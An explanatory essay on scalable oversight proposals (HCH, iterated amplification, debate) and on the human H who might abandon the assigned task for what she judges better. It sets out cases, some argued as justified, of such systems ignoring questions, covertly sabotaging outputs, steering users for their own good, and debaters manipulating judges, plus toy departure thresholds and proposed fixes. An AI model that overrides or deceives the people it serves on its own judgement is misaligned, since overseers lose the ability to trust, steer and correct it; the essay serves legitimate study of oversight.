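# When People Inside AI Systems Follow Their Own Judgement Instead of the Assigned Task

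## What does the person inside these systems do?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Some alignment proposals build a very capable system out of many small steps, each carried out by a person or a model that imitates one. The person might answer a short question, split a hard question into easier ones, or decide which of two AI systems argued better. Copying and training then turn these contributions into a system that can handle problems no individual could. Researchers class these proposals as work on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Two of the best known are iterated amplification and debate, which researchers at OpenAI set out in 2018. HCH is a thought experiment that describes an idealised form of iterated amplification.

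The person in each of these systems is called H. H can be one individual, but in a working system H would more likely be a supervised group of people who can use software and outside advice.

### Why there is a person at all

Training a machine-learning system requires some way to tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that training signal can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go. No such program exists for labelling photographs, but people can label them and a model can learn from those labels. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large network of computers. A person can't do these alone or tell by looking whether a machine has done them well. Trainers could in principle wait for results, but feedback on a transit system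 might take ten years, which is too slow for training.

Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard enough on user satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Satisfaction is a tempting proxy for what people want because it is easy to measure and usually goes along with it. But under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

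Designers train AI systems on people's judgements of particular cases because the real goal is hard to write down. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for psychologists and others to join the field, starts from the premise that human values in their full detail are too complex for simple rules. These values are hard to separate from facts about the world, and people with sound intuitions often can't state the rule behind them. But people can often look at a particular case and say which option is better.

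*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest, the person can demonstrate the behaviour. In harder ones, the person can't perform the behaviour but can recognise it. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a simulated robot did a backflip, though few people could steer it through one. In harder tasks still, a flaw in the answer may be too subtle for an unaided person to notice. HCH, iterated amplification and debate are meant for these tasks. Each tries to extend a person's judgement to problems they couldn't judge alone, while keeping that judgement as the standard for a good answer.

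Christiano and colleagues say that their method has no external measure of a good answer, and that the standard exists only in how H puts the pieces together. As a result, nobody can check H's work against a separate set of correct answers.

### One question in HCH

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano imagined a person, H, answering a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as H would if H could consult that same machine. H can therefore ask a copy of H, who can ask further copies, and so on without end. This forms a tree of copies of H, each of which handles one question and is called a Node.

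Suppose a city has two designs for a public transit system and wants to know which is better. (Christiano and colleagues use this example to illustrate amplification. It fits HCH equally well.) The Node at the top receives the question. She could go with her gut, but she has help, so she sends out three subquestions:

- Which design is more useful?
- Which design costs less in total?
- What risks or problems does each design have?

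A fresh copy of H receives each question. The copy with the cost question finds it too big and splits it again, into four. What will each design cost to build? What will it cost to maintain over the years? What non-financial burdens will it impose, such as disruption from construction? How should the city weigh money spent now against money spent later? Four more copies of H take these questions. The one with the construction question looks for comparable projects, estimates how this project differs from them, and writes back a figure for each design.

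The Nodes then pass their answers up. Suppose the first design is cheaper to build but more expensive to maintain, and building it would tear up the city centre for three years. The cost Node weighs these and reports that the first design is slightly cheaper overall but disruptive to the centre. The top Node reads this alongside the replies on usefulness and risk, decides that the second design is better, and returns that as the answer.

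No Node had to master the whole problem. Combining the results took judgement rather than arithmetic. H had to decide, for example, how much disruption a given saving was worth and which passengers counted for more when a route served some of them badly. She used her own judgement on such questions at every level of the tree, because the design calls for her to.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that worked on these ideas, gives a smaller example. H has to multiply 351 by 5019 and can hand off parts of the calculation, such as 300 times 5019, to other workers with the same instructions. Each worker has 15 minutes, and the whole tree has a fixed budget of calls. Without the limit on calls, the result would be HCH. The same page summarises H's job as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", meaning the Node that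 asked the question. This wording leaves some room for judgement, so a Node who spots a typo and answers the question her parent plainly meant is doing her job well.

Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an unlimited number of perfect copies of a person. Researchers treat it as an ideal that buildable systems can approach, and some formal variants replace the copies with a prediction algorithm.

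HCH rests on the hypothesis of factored cognition, which is that people can split hard thinking into small, mostly self-contained pieces, and that workers who never see the whole problem can do those pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea by asking the reader to imagine 15 minutes at a computer with 100 very fast assistants, each "just as capable and motivated as you are". If every assistant has 100 assistants of their own, 10,000 more people are working on the problem. It is unsettled whether hard problems can be split this way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites the summarising of whole books, piece by piece and with human feedback, as an early success on a realistic task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), published eight years after the founding papers, still treats which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

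### Iterated amplification: H decomposes and the model copies

Iterated amplification is the trainable version of this. Instead of perfect copies of H, H gets several copies of the current model, however bad it is. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which H answers a question with access to the model M. Imitative amplification, the simplest form, repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, so does Amp(M), which keeps the training target ahead of M.

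Christiano and colleagues, who call the model X, run four processes in parallel:

1. H takes a question, asks a series of subquestions, gets X's answers, and writes a final answer. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ then stands in for H and works through many more questions with X's help, which produces a large stock of questions and answers.
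4. X trains on that stock.

At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone, on questions simple enough to answer without help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for X to answer. X learns to answer the harder questions directly, and the cycle repeats with still harder ones. If all goes well, the finished model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. It need not reason the way the team would, because the tree of subquestions is used only in training and X may find its own shortcuts.

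H demonstrates how to split a question and how to combine the replies. X is supposed to learn the goal from these demonstrations as well as the skill, including value judgements such as H's decision that a quiet street matters more than a cheap tunnel.

The 2018 experiments showed that the training loop can work. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, X learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per puzzle, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But H was a hand-coded algorithm. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also could not test whether people would stick to decomposing them, because a hand-coded algorithm can only follow its code.

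Christiano and colleagues mention motivation once, when they compare their scheme with a human organisation. They argue that coordinating copies of X should be easier than running a team of people, because the copies are "trained exclusively to solve the problem they are given" and nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for X, but X learns from H, who is a person with preferences about many things. The argument does not apply to HCH, where every member of the team is H.

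### Debate: H judges

Irving and colleagues set debate up as a game between two AI agents, with H judging instead of splitting anything up. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then H reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can. H needs an instruction for picking the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

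In one example of a debate, a person, H, asks two AI agents where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, and H leans towards it because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that H's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change H's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. H didn't know about the passport problem or its solution before the debate, and didn't have to discover them alone, because each agent had an incentive to raise whatever would hurt the other's case.

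The method depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, and a modest judge can supervise much stronger debaters. An analogy from complexity theory suggests how much stronger. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. H can't count them. But Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, and if her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single number. H then settles the debate by checking whether that number is prime. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer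 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The judge in that theorem is an algorithm, and the judge in Irving and colleagues' reported experiment was also a program, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They tried a similar game with human players only informally, and they call it an empirical question whether human judges are sufficient.

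Researchers are still working on using debate to help judges reach correct answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% after it, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards when human supervision is scarce or weaker than the system it supervises. Accuracy is the natural measure in such work because it shows whether a judge who is trying to pick the right answer succeeds.

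### What all of them take for granted

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* says that debate, iterated amplification and their relatives "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". The designs assume that H does the assigned step. In HCH and amplification, H splits and answers the question she is given on behalf of whoever asked it. In debate, H gives the win to the agent who earned it under the instruction. This can go wrong in at least three quite different ways, all of which occur in marking school exams.

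In cases of **inability**, the person tries to do the assigned step but can't. For example, a teacher marks an essay on a book she has never read and gives a good grade to a confident student who has the plot wrong.

**Slackness** is when the person could do the step but doesn't bother. For example, a teacher with thirty scripts left to mark at midnight skims the first paragraph of each and writes down a B.

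In a **departure**, the person could do the assigned step and is willing to work hard, but deliberately does something else because she thinks it is better. For example, a teacher reads every word of an exam script, sees that it fails by the marking scheme, and passes it anyway because she believes the student deserves the university place he would lose if he failed.

These can look the same from outside, because each can leave an exam script with the wrong grade. An exam board can have a second marker check the script against the official marking scheme. Checking is harder for the designers of an amplification system, because H's answers are the nearest thing they have to a marking scheme.

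The founding papers focus mostly on whether people are able to do the task. Irving and colleagues ask whether people believe whatever they want to hear and whether they could follow a debate about mathematics they have never seen. They propose majority votes, better instructions, practice, and selecting the best judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds the hope of finding or training "superjudges", modelled on the amateur forecasters who beat many professionals. Ordinary management tools, such as pay and spot checks, are available for dealing with lack of effort.

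It is much less clear how any of this addresses departure, the subject from here on. The teacher who passes the failing student is neither incompetent nor lazy, and more training would teach her even more precisely which rule she is breaking. She may also be right to break it. That is a large part of why departure is awkward for designers, who chose a person for H because they wanted someone who cares how things turn out.

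## Why would a well-meaning person leave the assigned task?

Suppose the designers get the person they hoped for. H is honest, thoughtful and hardworking, and she cares about strangers. In some situations she leaves the assigned task because her values are good, and a system that copies her faithfully leaves it too.

### The capital of France

In a deliberately contrived example, H is asked "What is the capital of France?" She somehow knows for certain that outputting "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it.

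H writes "42", as any decent person would. If HCH works as intended, it also outputs "42", so the person who typed the question receives a number instead of the name of a city.

HCH failed at task alignment, which means reliably working on the task as assigned, because it was asked to name a capital and didn't. Yet it did exactly what H's values recommend. A system that replied "Paris" would have been task-aligned, but everyone would have died, and it is hard to see why anyone would call that system aligned with a good person.

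On most questions there is no conflict, because H wants the task done. On a normal day she has no reason to write anything but "Paris". Task alignment and alignment with H's values separate exactly where H, knowing what she knows, would rather the task went undone. There, no output satisfies both. Making H cleverer doesn't help, and making her a better person may make things worse. (A debate judge who sees more good in naming the wrong winner has the same choice to make.)

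Nobody will ever be in this position, but the case still undermines the usual reason for trusting a system that imitates H, which is that H is trustworthy and the system does what H would do. Someone who insists on "Paris" wants the system to do something H would not do. They may have good reasons for wanting that, but they can no longer rely on H's good character and need another argument that the system is safe.

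A faithful HCH would leave its assigned task if everyone in it discovered that the task was harmful, or trivial next to something else they could achieve that afternoon. Optimists sometimes compare HCH to a large, competent organisation that works on a problem, hands over the answer and stops. Competent organisations mostly do behave like that, but only while their members think the work is worth doing.

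Perhaps the task was only to return the best response to a piece of text, not to answer the question, in which case "42" is a model answer. Ought's summary of the job, to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked, could include this, since avoiding death is very helpful. Christiano's description of HCH also leans towards this reading. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, he calls it the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", which presumably includes judging whether a question deserves an answer, though he also thinks the model is pretty problematic.

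This is coherent, but anyone who adopts it has to follow it on ordinary days too. HCH then returns whatever text H thinks best, and the question is only one clue to what that is. Designers who asked it about storing nuclear waste would have to plan for a reply about something else.

### When the question isn't the best one

H might also leave the task when the world isn't doomed. Suppose the city asks HCH which of its two transit designs is better, and an accurate answer would improve the world by 1 unit. H can use the whole tree to look for the question most worth answering for this reader. Perhaps it concerns a cheap change to the water supply that would prevent a lot of illness. If an accurate answer to that question would improve the world by 1,000 units, an H who cares about the world will write about the water supply instead of the transit designs.

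The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody has measured anything like it. The underlying claim is only that people choose their questions with a tiny fraction of the knowledge HCH could use to choose them, so they are very unlikely to ask the best one available. The gap between the question they ask and the best one may be small for an engineer deep in a well-understood project, but it could be enormous for a council with a large budget and only a vague idea of what it could buy.

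H could write "the second design" and then add three paragraphs about water, as a good employee would. The objection is that the transit question is unlikely to be second on her list of the most valuable things to tell the city. If she can think of 100,000 more valuable things, the transit answer comes after all of them, and the council would stop reading before reaching it.

That objection seems hasty. One line about transit takes almost no time to write, and a council that gets its line is more likely to read on. So the thousandfold gap leads to a departure much less often than it first appears to. It still does when the direct answer uses up something scarce, such as H's 15 minutes or the tree's budget of calls, or would undermine the better message. For example, if the council will start digging tunnels as soon as it hears "the second design", and the tunnels will use up the money for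 the water supply, H can't give both answers and get what she wants.

The city could instead begin by asking HCH which question to ask, or just for the most useful information it can provide. H then has no reason to leave the assigned task, because it matches what she wants to do. But HCH now supplies the questions as well as the answers, and the council carries out the results, so the council is closer to being a tool than HCH is.

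That might be fine if everybody knew that HCH had good values, but it has become harder to find out. Normally, when a system ignores requests or steers its users, this is a sign of a fault, and people can investigate. But a well-meaning HCH might do both for the users' own good, so someone who saw it manipulate the council couldn't tell from that alone whether to be alarmed.

### The same person with far more computation

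Designers could watch H work for years and see that she answers what people ask and never misleads anyone. They might then expect HCH to behave the same way, since it consists only of copies of H.

They would mostly have learned about H's goals under one particular set of resources. H's values are what she cares about for its own sake, such as people not suffering. Her goals, as meant here, are what she pursues because it serves those values in her circumstances, so they can change completely while her values stay the same.

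If a nurse whose goal each morning is to finish the ward round on time were given a trillion dollars, she would probably stop doing ward rounds and start building hospitals. Her character wouldn't have changed, and her friends could not have ruled out the hospitals just because she had never built one before.

Joining HCH is a change on that scale. At her desk, H can do little better with a question about bus routes than answer it well. As the top Node in an unlimited tree, she could commission the equivalent of centuries of research into whatever she thinks matters most and show the result to the person who asked about buses. How much good the research does depends on what that person can do with it. A government can do more with a fact that would save lives than a schoolchild can, and H may be able to tell from the question who is asking. For example, a question about how to run a metro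 line under a hospital is unlikely to come from a schoolchild.

The same reasoning applies to honesty. We can reasonably expect that an H who takes no pleasure in manipulating people won't do it for fun inside HCH, because that only requires her values to carry over. We can be much less confident that she will never mislead anyone as a means to an end, since she may be so honest at her desk partly because she has never had much to gain from lying.

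Suppose officials ask a well-meaning person for an efficient railway timetable. She works out from the destinations and passenger numbers that the officials are deporting people to camps, and there is no time to talk them out of it. Most people would hope she deliberately sends back a timetable that doesn't work, without telling the officials.

That example favours H because nearly every reader agrees with her about the camps. The designers chose H because they trust her values, but her values aren't quite theirs, let alone those of every questioner. She may be as sure about factory farming or the national debt as she is about deportations. An H who is willing to ruin the timetable is also willing to ruin a report for a meat company, and many people who would cheer her for ruining the timetable would be horrified if she ruined the report.

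### A simple rule for when H departs

A toy model illustrates how H's confidence and the size of the stakes trade off. Nobody has fitted it to a real person.

Let the direct answer be worth 1. H has an alternative in mind that is worth V if she is right about it and nothing if she is wrong, and she gives herself a probability p of being right. Departing also costs c whether or not she is right, because it breaks the rule and damages trust. On average, then, departing is worth pV − c and staying is worth 1. H departs when

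pV > 1 + c

which is the same as p > (1 + c) / V.

With V = 1,000 and c = 500, she departs once p exceeds 0.501. Even though her alternative is a thousand times better than the direct answer, she has to think she is slightly more likely than not to be right. The threshold is this high almost entirely because breaking the rule counts 500 against departing. If c were zero, she would depart on anything above one chance in a thousand. If V and c were both 500, she would never depart, because departing would be worth less than the direct answer even if she were certain she was right.

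The problem arises when V grows and c stays the same. The table holds c at 500. The middle column uses the rule above, and the right-hand column differs only in assuming that a mistaken departure does as much harm as a correct one would do good.

| Value of the alternative (V) | H departs above this p if a mistake only wastes the answer | H departs above this p if a mistake does harm equal to V |
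|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.835 | 0.918 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.751 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.503 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

When a mistake only wastes the answer, every tenfold rise in V cuts the required confidence by a factor of ten. At V = 1,000,000, H abandons the task at a confidence of about one in two thousand. Raising the penalty c a hundredfold, to 50,000, brings that threshold back up to about 5%, but it falls again as V rises further. To keep H on the task at any stakes, c has to grow along with V. In the France case, V is everybody's survival and p is 1, so it is hard to imagine a large enough penalty.

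If a mistaken departure does as much harm as a correct one does good, H departs only when pV − (1 − p)V > 1 + c, and the threshold for p never drops below one half, however large V gets. This version is probably more accurate for dramatic acts like sabotaging a timetable. An H who takes the risk of doing harm seriously won't leave the task for a small chance of doing a lot of good, but she will still leave if the stakes are high and she is fairly confident.

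She should also be suspicious of that confidence. If H picks the alternative that seems most valuable from thousands, she will tend to pick one she has overestimated, because overestimating an alternative moves it up her ranking. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Udell, a writer who studied philosophy, also warns in a collection of notes, *David Udell's Shortform*, that when someone finds a strong argument easily, there may be equally strong ones on the other side. A sensible H lowers p for both reasons. In the version where mistakes are harmless, this restrains her less than one might hope, since halving p only doubles the V she needs before she leaves.

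### Would H keep her promise?

So far H has been a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. Most people aren't entirely like that. H agreed to do a job, and if she is as good as the designers think, wouldn't she feel bound by the agreement?

Even a consequentialist has reasons to stick to the task. If the designers can't count on H to answer the question they asked, they can't safely use any of her answers, including the thousands she gave in good faith. That loss belongs in c and could be far larger than one questioner's annoyance. Udell puts the general point this way: "Become consequentialist enough, and it'll wrap back around to being a bit deontological." On a deontological view, some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would turn out better.

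"A bit" seems right. A consequentialist H does even better, by her own standards, with a policy of answering every question except when the stakes are gigantic and she is sure. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who defended judging each act by its results, thought that anyone who keeps a rule while knowing that breaking it would do more good is guilty of rule worship. Her promise is therefore of uncertain value to the designers. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that if everyone knows a person keeps promises only when keeping them is best, her promising adds nothing, because people already expected her to do whatever seemed best.

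For a non-consequentialist, a promise is in itself a reason to do what was promised. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), imagined a case in which keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. He thought that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. He also thought it clearly right to miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident.

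An H who thinks like Ross acts as if c were much higher. She writes about transit even when writing about water would do somewhat more good, but she writes "42" when the world is at stake. Ross didn't say how much good it takes to outweigh a promise, so he gives no firm answer for cases in between, such as when the water supply is worth a thousand times as much.

Joseph Raz's account of promises comes closer to what the designers want. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he argued that some reasons exclude others from consideration. One of his examples is a soldier whose commander orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives the soldier good arguments for disobeying. The soldier doesn't dispute them, but he thinks being under orders means it isn't his place to act on them.

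If H treats her assignment like this, she never compares pV with 1 + c, so a larger V doesn't sway her and the table above doesn't describe her. She might agree that the city should be thinking about water and still write about transit, because the city gets to choose the question. But even Raz's soldier admits that he would have to refuse an order to commit an atrocity. An H who accepts that exclusion has limits answers the transit question, ruins the deportation timetable and writes "42".

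John Rawls reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how practices work. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), he pointed out that a baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time has misunderstood the game. Promising is a practice too, and someone whose only explanation for breaking a promise is that it seemed best on the whole has misunderstood what promising is for. A person can still ask whether the practice is a good one, but that is a question for whoever sets the rules, and H isn't doing that job while she is filling in the answer box.

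Some duties come with a job and don't need a separate promise. In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon defended the idea that institutional roles carry their own moral requirements, which depend on what the role is for. A court interpreter, for example, may think that a witness is ruining his case and that she could phrase his evidence much better. She still translates what he said and changes nothing, because the court can't function without someone who does that.

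H's position is a lot like the interpreter's, particularly low down in the tree. The Node working out construction costs has seen only one fragment of the problem and doesn't know why her parent wants the figure. She is badly placed to judge that something else matters more, so her p should be low, and she loses little by deferring to the division of labour. The top Node has a better claim to know what is going on, and so has a better excuse for leaving the assigned task.

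The person who received a promise can also release the promiser from it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains that breaking a promise is wrong because the other person wanted to be able to count on something and the promiser deliberately let them. On this view, H should ask the council whether it would prefer to hear about water instead of deciding that on the city's behalf. She could return "I think there is a more important question here; shall I answer that instead?" A Node lower down could send the same message to her parent.

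This is probably what a conscientious non-consequentialist would do in the ordinary thousandfold case. A consequentialist might well do it too, since it takes one exchange and keeps the designers' trust. It requires somebody to be there to reply, which is more likely if H works in a supervised team than if she works alone. It also fails when asking would reveal her plan to people who would refuse, as the officials would if she asked permission to sabotage their timetable.

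It's unclear how far H's promise extends. She agreed to answer questions, perhaps imagining 15 minutes at a computer, and is now at the top of a tree that could outthink every university in the world. People generally accept that a promise weakens when circumstances change in ways nobody foresaw. For example, a babysitter who promised to stay until ten hasn't promised to stay if the house catches fire. H could sincerely believe that her agreement never covered this situation, and she might be right.

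If the designers want H to answer "Paris" every time, they need someone stricter than any H described so far. Immanuel Kant's view of lying comes close to the strictness required. In a 1797 essay, he held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. An H who felt that way about her assignment would answer "Paris" even if it meant letting the world end. She would be very predictable, but few designers would choose her.

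## Will a debate judge reward the answer to the question asked?

A debate judge has less room to depart from the assigned task than a Node in HCH, because she only names a winner. She can't put "42" in the answer box herself, but she can give the win to a debater who put it there. Joe Collman, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, argues that a judge who cares about consequences will usually do this once the debaters are good enough. He calls this the question-ignoring argument.

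In Collman's example, a judge is instructed to select the response that best answers the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that giving him the win would be best for the world by the judge's own values. Collman expects Bob to win, even though Alice's response obviously answers the question better.

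Under some instructions, Bob would deserve to win. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the win to whoever said the most useful true thing, and a plan that prevents extinction is more useful than "4". A judge who picks Bob under that wording is following the instructions, though the user still doesn't get the answer to the sum. Picking Bob is a departure only under Collman's stricter wording.

### Why the question drops out

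Collman's judge is a consequentialist. Whatever her instructions are, she always asks which verdict would be best for the world according to her values. Usually that is the verdict the instructions call for, but if enough good depends on a different verdict, she gives that one.

Collman claims that an optimal debater can always offer information that does enough good for the judge to reward it over an answer to the question. An optimal debater in the fullest sense has perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, so timely information from it is extremely valuable, even if nobody asked for it.

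That information is also unlikely to have much to do with the question. Suppose the rules limit each answer to k bits, where a bit is the information in one yes or no, and we want the text within that limit that would improve the world most if it won. We would be choosing from the same texts whether the user asked about arithmetic or buses. The question makes a difference only where it saves space. For example, if the user asks what 2 + 2 is, Bob can write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4".

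Bob could apparently write "4" and then the plan, but Collman argues that under a tight limit even one character has a better use. That might matter to a judge who could tell a perfect plan from the same plan with one character missing, but no human judge can. Given two nearly identical plans, one of which also gets the sum right, she would surely pick that one. "What is 2 + 2?" is therefore an odd example, because the answer takes almost no space. The argument is stronger when a direct answer would use up most of the available space or time, as with H's 15 minutes.

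No real debater plays optimally, but Collman thinks the trouble could start soon after a general question-answerer becomes useful, around when it becomes better than its users at choosing what to ask next. The information it offers instead of an answer then only has to be valuable enough to outweigh what the judge thinks is lost by breaking the rules (c in the earlier toy model). He expects a gradual slide in which debaters clarify questions, then adjust and extend them, then append things nobody asked about, and finally stop answering. By then designers couldn't steer training by asking different questions, because the output would depend on the state of the world and not on what they asked.

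Designers would also lose a safety precaution. They might allow only questions on which they trust honest answers to win, but this doesn't help if the winning answer can be about anything. A debater who can pick any subject can pick the one on which the judge is easiest to fool, and plans to save the world may well be such a subject.

Collman is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play in front of a human consequentialist. He is about 70% sure that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that designers can't safely ignore it.

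### Why the verdict matters when the judge can read both answers

Commenters on Collman's post pointed out that the judge has already read Bob's plan by the time she votes, so she could name Alice the winner and then carry out Bob's plan. At first this looks like a complete answer.

He replied with a story. The judge, the debaters and the people who write the questions are all in one building, which is on fire, about to fall off a cliff and at high risk of an elephant stampede. The question is "What time should we have lunch?" Alice convinces the judge that there's a fire and adds that there are several other major threats, while Bob recommends one o'clock.

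The judge can leave the burning building whichever debater she picks. But her verdict also trains the debaters to produce more of whatever wins. If Bob wins, they learn to recommend a time for lunch even when the building is on fire. A judge who wants to hear about the cliff and the elephants therefore has a good reason to pick Alice, and she can find it without any unusual reasoning.

This changes what V stands for in the toy model. The judge already has the valuable information, so V is only the value of making later answers more like this one. In a training run of 100,000 debates, one verdict has very little effect on the debaters, including on their habit of answering the question, so for a pure consequentialist the gain and the loss shrink together. But a judge who feels bound by her promise breaks the whole promise each time she departs from the rules, however small the effect on training.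 She therefore has a stronger reason to follow them than H had when H's own answer went straight to the council.

She could also answer the lunch question now and ask about dangers afterwards. That is plainly a bad idea in a fire, and Collman argues that even a short delay does great harm when the information is less urgent. He estimates, very roughly, that the expansion of the universe puts two stars per second permanently out of reach, with an expected loss of at least 10^20 possible future lives. He thinks the expected loss per second from existential risk is far greater. A judge who counts possible future lives this way may be willing to break a rule to save a minute. Many decent people don't count them this way, and they could follow the rules and ask a better question next.

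Consequentialism also gives the judge a reason to keep the rules, since a system that stops answering questions may be harder to train and less safe. Collman thinks this favours keeping them some of the time. The judge could reward the direct answer with a probability that depends on context, or insist on direct answers only when the question is important. Under the second policy, a debater who would rather not answer can argue that the question is unimportant.

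If the judge knows that training is over, she no longer has this reason to reward a non-answer. One commenter suspected that debaters would keep ignoring questions anyway, because training had rewarded this. Collman expects debaters who knew training had stopped to adapt, since any general question-answerer has to handle new situations.

### Attempts to keep the judge on the question

Designers could throw away the output of every debate that a human judges and use her verdict only for training. Users would see output only from debates judged by an AI model trained to predict human verdicts. This would stop the human judge from changing the world by choosing what users read, but she could still do so by choosing what the debaters learn, so Bob still wins in Collman's example.

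They could instead choose a judge who follows rules regardless of the outcome, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". Collman worries that a very capable debater might talk such a judge out of his principles, and that the judge might reward a correct answer that is dangerous to publish. A second judge who does care about consequences could filter the results. Collman doubts that anyone would stick to the rules in all circumstances, and says he wouldn't want a system built on the values of someone who did.

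That standard seems too high. Designers need a judge who departs from the question asked rarely enough for the rest of her verdicts to be useful, not one who would still recommend lunch in a burning building. Plenty of people manage this when they referee sports or sit on juries, but they haven't faced a debater who can always find the best available reason to make an exception.

Restricting the answers is more promising. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical treatment of debate, Kovařík and Carey (2019) include the set of permitted answers among the designer's choices. If the only options are "yes" and "no", neither debater can submit a plan to prevent extinction. Collman agrees that this seems to remove the problem in practice, though a judge could still pick the wrong option because of its consequences.

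Restricting a system to yes-or-no answers makes it less useful. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one option from about a million, but only if somebody has already listed the million. The restriction may even be unsafe, because sometimes the only good answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding. If the restricted system is too slow or clumsy, people will use a less safe one instead.

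Restricting the answers may also help less than Collman suggests. He points out that at every turn the debaters choose between justifying what they have already said and offering something new that the judge will value. Suppose the question is whether 2 + 2 is 5, and the debater arguing for "yes" spends all his turns on the extinction plan. He can still ask the judge to let him win for providing the plan, even though he can't submit it as his answer. The restriction probably has to cover the arguments as well.

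Another idea is to add a third agent whose only job is to argue for following the rules. Training this advocate would probably require human judgement, which raises the original problem again. With optimal debaters, the advocate would also have nothing to add, because if a persuasive case for the rules existed, a debater would already have given the direct answer and made that case. Against weaker debaters, the advocate might work some of the time, say 30%, which Collman compares to a saving throw in a game.

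A non-human judge could in principle be more reliable. A model that predicts human verdicts won't do, because it will predict the departures too. The judge would have to promote human values within fixed limits instead of applying those values consistently, and Collman doesn't know how to build one. (Replacing H with an obedient assistant is a version of this idea.)

Designers could also show the judge only a small piece of the debate. She might see a conclusion such as "the rules should be broken here" without the argument for it, alongside an instruction to assess one narrow claim. Collman thinks she would probably assess the claim. He doesn't rule out that a superintelligent debater could persuade a well-trained judge to break the rules in 1,000 characters, but he expects the problem to be smaller in formats like this. Combined with restricted answers, this looks like the best of the fixes,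 because together they remove the reward for changing the subject and most of the room to argue for it.

### Does the argument need a gullible judge?

Collman suggests that a judge would, for good reasons, choose answers that ignore the question, and also that a debate system with this property is probably undesirable. One commenter thought these claims conflicted. If the property is undesirable and people can know that, the commenter argued, a rational judge can know it too and refuse to choose those answers. If she chooses them anyway, a debater has manipulated her, which was already a known problem.

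Collman agreed with much of this. He said he meant judges who are highly rational by human standards but still have inconsistencies that a strong debater could exploit. A judge can think that ignoring questions is bad in general and still believe, perhaps wrongly, that this case is different. She can't bind herself in advance, and a second layer of oversight only means the debater has to persuade both layers.

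His main reply was that justified departures make unjustified ones harder to detect. Someone who saw a non-answer win couldn't tell from that alone whether anything was wrong, as with the well-meaning HCH that manipulated the council.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debaters are manipulating the judge, and that non-answers win 90% of manipulated debates. If non-answers win 1% of honest debates, then seeing one win raises the chance of manipulation from 10% to 91%. If they win 60% of honest debates, the chance rises only to about 14%, and few people would stop a training run over that.

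This shows that departures have a downside even when each is correct, but not that a sensible judge would depart most of the time, because she can weigh that downside too. In the building example, she should still pick Alice. But if the question is about transit and someone offers a good idea about the water supply, she might decide that keeping non-answers rare matters more than slightly strengthening the signal in favour of good ideas.

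Designers could also make that choice easier for her by regularly running a separate debate on "What should we know that we haven't asked about?" Alice's warning could win there without breaking any rule, so the judge would have much less reason to reward it under the lunch question. A non-answer that won an ordinary debate would be suspicious again. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it wouldn't help with a fire that can't wait for the next debate. Debaters in the separate debates could still choose any subject to mislead people about, but at least everyone would know to check those debates most carefully.

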